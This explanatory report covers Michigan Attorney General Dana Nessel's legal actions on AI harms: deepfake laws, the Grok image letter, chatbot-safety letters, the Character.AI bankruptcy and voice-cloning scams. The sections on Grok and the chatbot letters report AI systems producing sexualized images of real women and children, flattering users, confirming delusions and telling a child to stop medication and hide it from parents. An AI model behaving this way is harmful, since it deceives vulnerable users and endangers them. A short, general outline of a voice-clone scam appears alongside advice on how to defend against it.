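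The ban's prospects are less certain. Both rulings came from trial courts and do not bind judges in Michigan, and the ban's intent requirement gives Michigan a better case than Hawaii had. But a judge would probably still apply strict scrutiny and could ask why the state needs a criminal penalty when the candidate can reply publicly. The answer matters beyond Michigan because about 31 states regulate political deepfakes and at least 28 of them require disclosure, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026).

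### Fake sexual images of adults

In August 2025, Whitmer signed House Bills 4047 and 4048, which prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people (Michigan Governor's Office, 2025). House Bill 4047 became the *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (Michigan Legislature, 2025) and took effect on August 26. It covers realistic fakes that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in a sexual act.

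Under the act, a person who intentionally creates or shares such a fake commits a crime if he knew, or reasonably should have known, that it would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm. Someone who makes a fake nude of a coworker can therefore be guilty even if he never sends it to anyone. The basic offense carries up to a year in jail and a $3,000 fine. It becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison and a $5,000 fine, if the offender posts the image on a website, wants to profit or wants to harass the victim, among other circumstances.

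Labeling an image as a deepfake is not a general defense, and consent counts only if the person shown signed a written agreement describing the image. The act makes exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations, medical treatment and matters of public interest. The free-speech objection is weaker than for political deepfakes because the act mostly protects people's privacy. The hardest case would be a sexual deepfake of a politician that its maker called satire.

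Victims can sue under a pseudonym for damages, their legal fees and any profit the offender made. The act gives the attorney general no special role, so prosecution falls mainly to the counties. In December 2026 the Oakland County prosecutor charged a man with creating and sharing a fake nude of a woman. The prosecutor called it the county's first case of its kind, according to WXYZ's *Oakland County prosecutor announces first-of-its-kind deep fake charge* (2026).

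The federal Take It Down Act only partly overlaps with Michigan's law. Its ban on publishing intimate images applies to real photographs as well as fakes, and carries up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. The federal act does not punish someone who only creates a fake, and it does not itself let victims sue. Its main addition is to require platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which the Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce since May 2026. Michigan's act, by contrast, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A victim in Michigan is better off with both laws, which supports Nessel's argument that federal protections should add to state ones.

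### The Grok letter

Around the start of 2026, users of X prompted xAI's chatbot, Grok, to "undress" women and children in pictures. One analysis found that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a 24-hour period, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). Not all sexually suggestive images are illegal, so the figure is a better measure of how many such images Grok produced than of how many crimes were committed.

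Nessel was one of 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI that January. Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania led the letter, according to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026). The attorneys general asked how xAI would stop Grok from making such images, delete existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content. They acknowledged that xAI's recent safeguards seemed to have reduced the volume of these images, but wanted assurance that the improvement would last.

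Nessel went further in her own statement in the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026): "xAI must immediately disable Grok's ability to produce this kind of exploitative material." She also spoke of tools that "deliberately" make exploitation easier. As evidence of intent, the attorneys general cited xAI's marketing, which they said had used Grok's permissiveness as a selling point.

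That allegation could matter under Michigan law because the deepfake act protects an AI developer from liability only if it did not design, market or deploy its tool for making sexual deepfakes without consent, and if its terms of service prohibit explicit deepfakes. A company that advertised such a use would lose that protection. A victim who sued would still have to persuade a court that xAI, and not just the user who typed the prompt, had created the image.

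### Child sexual abuse material

More than two years earlier, on September 5, 2023, Nessel and 53 other attorneys general asked Congress to study how abusers use AI to exploit children and to propose legislation (NAAG, 2023). They wanted a group of experts devoted to the subject and wanted existing restrictions expanded to cover AI-generated material, according to Axios' *Attorneys general* (2023).

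They distinguished three uses of AI, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Urges Congress to Study and Respond to Harmful Effects* (2023) summarizes. An abuser can alter a picture of a child who was never physically abused, create new images of a child who was physically abused, or generate images of a child who does not exist. In the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Urges Congress to Study Artificial Intelligence and Its Harmful Effects* (2023), Nessel said that "abusers are already taking advantage" of the technology.

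Since 2003, federal law has covered computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor. Michigan's definition of child sexually abusive material also includes computer-generated images that appear to show someone under 18 in a sexual act. Possession generally carries up to four years in prison, distribution up to seven and production up to 20. Both county prosecutors and the attorney general can bring charges. With these laws already in place, the better argument for the letter was that AI had made such images far easier to produce, and that investigators could lose time trying to identify children who did not exist.

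Congress does not appear to have created the expert group. It did cover minors in the Take It Down Act, which sets a higher maximum sentence of three years for publishing their images. Michigan's 2025 act protects people of any age, so it also applies to a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate. Both laws help with altered pictures of real children but do little about images of entirely fictional children.

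AI-generated images of child sexual abuse raise the most difficult constitutional question. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography because the government had justified such bans by pointing to the abuse of real children during production, which virtual images do not require. States can still prohibit the material if it is obscene. In keeping with that ruling, Michigan's definition requires prosecutors to prove obscenity only when an image uses no part of a real child. They must then show that the image appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. AI makes the distinction between real and virtual children harder to apply, since a model may have learned from photographs of thousands of real children without reproducing any one of them.

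## Chatbots, scams and Michigan's consumer protection law

Michigan has laws on deepfakes, but Nessel has to use older statutes for most other harms from AI. The most useful is the Michigan Consumer Protection Act of 1976, which the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd describes as a ban on unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices in trade or commerce. Like the state laws behind the October 2026 suits against OpenAI, it doesn't mention AI but can still apply to a chatbot company.

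For most of Nessel's time in office, however, the Act did not cover many of the businesses that Michigan residents deal with.

### The exemption for licensed businesses

The Act exempts any "transaction or conduct specifically authorized" under laws that a state or federal regulator administers. The law firm Varnum (2026) explains that the Michigan Supreme Court interpreted this exemption very broadly in *Smith v. Globe Life Insurance Co.* (1999) and *Liss v. Lewiston-Richards, Inc.* (2007). After those rulings, courts asked only whether the law authorized the general type of business. A licensed used-car dealer who lied about a car's accident history could answer that the state had authorized him to sell cars, and the Act would not apply.

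Nessel challenged the rulings through an investigation of the drug maker Eli Lilly. In 2022 she got a court's permission to issue subpoenas about the company's insulin prices, and asked for a declaration that the exemption did not block her inquiry. An Ingham County judge ruled against her because the US Food and Drug Administration regulates insulin sales, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan, and the Court of Appeals agreed. In November 2025 her lawyers asked the state Supreme Court to overrule *Smith* and *Liss*, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General Team Argues for Reversal* (2025).

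On July 31, 2026, the court did so by a vote of 4 to 3. The majority held that *Smith* and *Liss* had effectively deleted the words "specifically authorized" from the statute, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Courts must now ask whether the law authorizes the particular conduct in dispute, so a dealer's license to sell cars does not authorize lying about them.

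Justice Kyra Harris Bolden, who wrote the dissent, argued that Nessel had no right to a declaration because Nessel had not yet alleged that Eli Lilly broke the law. The dissent objected to how Nessel brought the case, so the close vote does not show that three justices favored the broad exemption. Michigan Public's *Split Michigan Supreme Court overturns rules against insulin maker, setting new precedent* (2026) reported that Nessel still had not accused the company of wrongdoing. The case went back to the trial court.

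Business groups disliked the ruling, and the Michigan Chamber (2026) warned that more than 80 regulated industries and professions now faced duplicative oversight and frivolous lawsuits. A licensed business may have to answer to both its regulator and the attorney general for the same conduct. But Nessel's office argued in *AG Nessel on MSC Reversing Controversial Consumer Protection Decisions* (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2026) that the old exemption applied even when the regulator could not help the customer. Nessel said her staff had turned away parents whom grocery stores had overcharged for baby formula.

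The legislature could make the change more durable by writing the narrower exemption into the Act. Sam Singh, a Democratic state senator who has led work on consumer protection bills, called the ruling "a major win." The ruling makes a bill less urgent, but a later court could overrule a 4–3 decision more easily than it could disregard a clear statute.

### What the ruling changes for AI

The ruling matters most when a licensed business uses AI. If a car dealer's chatbot tells a buyer that a wrecked car has never been in an accident, the dealer can no longer claim exemption from the Act just because he is licensed. The ruling changes less for a company such as OpenAI, which does not need a license of this kind to offer a chatbot.

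That could change if Congress creates a federal system for approving AI models. Under the old rulings, a developer with federal approval could have argued that Michigan's Act no longer covered its product, even if Congress had not preempted state law. Now the developer would have to show that federal law specifically authorized the conduct that Nessel's successor was suing over.

The case also complicates Nessel's argument against the moratorium. When she told Congress in 2025 that states had to be able to protect their residents, one of the largest restrictions on her consumer protection work came from Michigan's Supreme Court. Lifting that restriction supports her claim that states can protect people from AI, but it also means Michigan would keep more power under a moratorium that exempted generally applicable laws.

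Nessel had five months left in office when the court ruled, and she does not appear to have sued a chatbot company under the Act.

### The letters to chatbot companies

Nessel did not sign the first of two large multistate letters to chatbot companies in 2025. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent it on August 25 on behalf of attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions. It went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and companion chatbot makers such as Character Technologies and Replika.

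The attorneys general were responding to internal Meta documents that had allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children." They also cited lawsuits alleging that one chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide and that another had suggested that a teenager kill his parents. They promised to hold companies accountable for knowingly harming children but did not ask for particular safeguards. The National Association of Attorneys General noted that they did not propose specific enforcement actions either. Replika replied that it shared their commitment and had designed its product only for adults, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*.

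Nessel's absence is weak evidence that she disagreed, because she signed a more demanding letter, dated December 9, to the same 13 companies. Forty-two attorneys general took part, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) concerns "sycophantic" outputs, in which a model flatters or agrees with a user to win approval, and "delusional" outputs, which are false or likely to mislead.

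The attorneys general blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Because people often like answers that agree with them, this training can make a model more likely to confirm a false belief. A chatbot might, for example, insist to someone in a mental health crisis that his delusion is real.

They linked chatbots to hospitalizations for psychosis and to several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They also described disturbing conversations on children's accounts. In one, a chatbot told a user to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the user's parents.

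The attorneys general presented these conversations as reported by parents, but many came from an investigation by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group whose adult researchers had posed as children. Such tests are good evidence of what a chatbot will do with a child's account, but poor evidence of how often real children have these conversations. The deaths involved real people, but it is harder to establish how much a chatbot contributed to any one of them.

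The attorneys general asked for 16 changes and gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to them. They wanted companies to test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, let outsiders audit the models, and recall products they could not make safe. They also asked companies to show users a permanent on-screen warning, notify anyone exposed to a potentially harmful output of this kind, and have chatbots adjust their conversations to a user's age.

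Some of these demands are practical, especially testing before release and blocking encouragement of self-harm on children's accounts. The duty to notify users is harder to apply because the definition of a delusional output covers any false answer and any output that makes the software seem human. A company would have to decide which of millions of ordinary mistakes were harmful enough to require a notice.

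The attorneys general warned that companies might be breaking laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy, and that some conversations could be crimes. None of the specific statutes they cited was from Michigan. Nessel's most obvious basis for a civil case would have been the Michigan Consumer Protection Act.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns, while Microsoft declined to comment, according to California Insider. OpenAI also described its continuing work to recognize distress and direct people to support, but its statement did not commit it to any of the 16 changes.

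### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Nessel gained more legal leverage over Character.AI when its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its users chat with fictional characters, and many have discussed their mental health and relationships with them. A bankrupt company ordinarily needs a judge's approval to sell its main assets, so the states could ask for conditions on the sale.

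Two days later, a coalition of attorneys general filed a notice of interest in the case. The Michigan Department of Attorney General announced Nessel's involvement in *Attorney General Nessel Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states set out what they would want from a buyer and reserved their right to object later. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the filing was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection.

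They wanted age checks that did not rely only on the birthdate users typed in, limits on open-ended chats with minors, and the removal of characters that posed as doctors or therapists. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale. The company had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as minors, but the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse that policy. Only Kentucky had sued the company by then, in January 2026.

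In early November, the company's standard sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. At the states' urging, however, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who examines how a sale would affect users' data.

Later that month, Michigan was one of 41 states that, along with the District of Columbia, formally objected to the sale of users' chats, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The proposed sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The chats would come with users' internet addresses and with risk scores that the company had assigned to some of them.

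The dispute was partly about what Character.AI had promised. Its privacy policy, quoted in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), said that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration." The states argued that auctioning the chats would break that promise. But Bot Mutiny pointed out that the policy did not promise not to transfer data, and federal bankruptcy law's special protection for customer data depends on such a promise. The company could therefore argue that passing chats to a new owner of the service is different from selling them to a data broker.

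The states' stronger argument was that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. A user who had accepted that policy would then have no assurance that the next owner would follow it, even if the service looked the same.

On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new firm backed by the investment company Octave Advisors, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their accounts and chat histories, but that the accounts and associated data of users under 18 would not be transferred.

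Excluding minors' data is the clearest protection for users so far from any of the chatbot actions that Nessel joined. The states' objection probably contributed, though the ombudsman was also reviewing the sale and the company did not explain the decision. But an exclusion based on the company's records would miss children it had classified as adults, and the states had warned that poor age checks had probably led it to misclassify many.

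The sale was not final in early December. The judge had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8 and could still reject the sale or add conditions. The buyer said it was committed to high privacy standards, but users would be better protected if the judge made specific standards part of the sale order.

### The OpenAI investigation and the children's safety bill

It is unclear whether Michigan is part of the multistate investigation of OpenAI that became public in June 2026. New York served the company with a subpoena for records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). Colorado was also among the states leading the investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The December letter also had 42 participants, but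 they may not be the same states.

A subpoena is more forceful than a letter because a court can order a company to comply with it, but it does not establish that the company broke the law. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and that it already had measures to protect customers, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

Nessel's position on a November 2026 letter about children online is also unconfirmed. The signers urged Congress to pass the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort* (2026) describes the bill as setting minimum standards for social media and gaming platforms while leaving states free to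 go further. Nessel has sought the same kind of federal floor for AI. The bill's support from 45 attorneys general suggests that Republicans will accept new federal rules for technology companies when the rules concern children and states keep their powers.

### Voice-cloning calls

The same software that gives a chatbot a natural voice can help a thief impersonate a relative. A "family emergency" scam using a cloned voice typically works like this:

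1. The scammer finds a recording of someone's voice, often in a video on social media.
2. He uploads it to voice-cloning software, which can imitate the speaker from a short sample.
3. He finds a relative's telephone number and may disguise his own so that a familiar name appears on the screen.
4. The relative hears the cloned voice say that there has been an accident or an arrest. An accomplice posing as a lawyer or police officer may then take over, so the clone has to be convincing for only a few seconds.
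5. The caller demands secrecy and immediate payment in a form that is hard to recover, such as gift cards, cryptocurrency or cash handed to a courier.

Consumer protection offices, including Nessel's, advise people who get emergency calls like this to hang up and call the relative on a number they already have. This works because a scammer can fake the number on an incoming call but ordinarily cannot answer the relative's real phone. Families can also agree in advance on a code word, which a scammer would need to know even if he can make a cloned voice say anything.

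Such advice matters because scammers are hard to prosecute. The caller may be overseas, and the money may be gone within hours. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That total covers all impostor scams, including those by people posing as tax officials or grandchildren, and does not separate out losses due to cloned voices.

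Nessel has worked with other states on AI robocalls through a task force of 51 attorneys general. In February 2024 the task force warned Life Corporation, a Texas company that investigators had linked to calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission imposed the main penalty, a $6 million fine on the political consultant behind the calls. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

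Attorneys general have since focused on the telephone companies that carry such calls. In September 2026, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, 49 of them pressed for stronger rules requiring carriers to know which companies send them traffic. Whether Michigan took part is unconfirmed. This approach could stop more calls than pursuing individual scammers, because one carrier may pass along calls from many scammers.

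### Electricity for AI data centers

Nessel has also challenged electricity contracts for AI data centers on behalf of utility customers. A large data center may require a utility to build new power plants and lines, and households could pay part of the cost if the contract charges the data center too little or lets it leave too early. In December 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, approved DTE Energy's contracts for a Saline Township data center planned for Oracle and OpenAI. The commission did not hold the full contested hearing Nessel wanted, in which other parties could have examined the evidence and questioned witnesses. On October 30, 2026, she announced in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts* (2026) that she was challenging another approval. That challenge appears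 to have been still undecided in early December.
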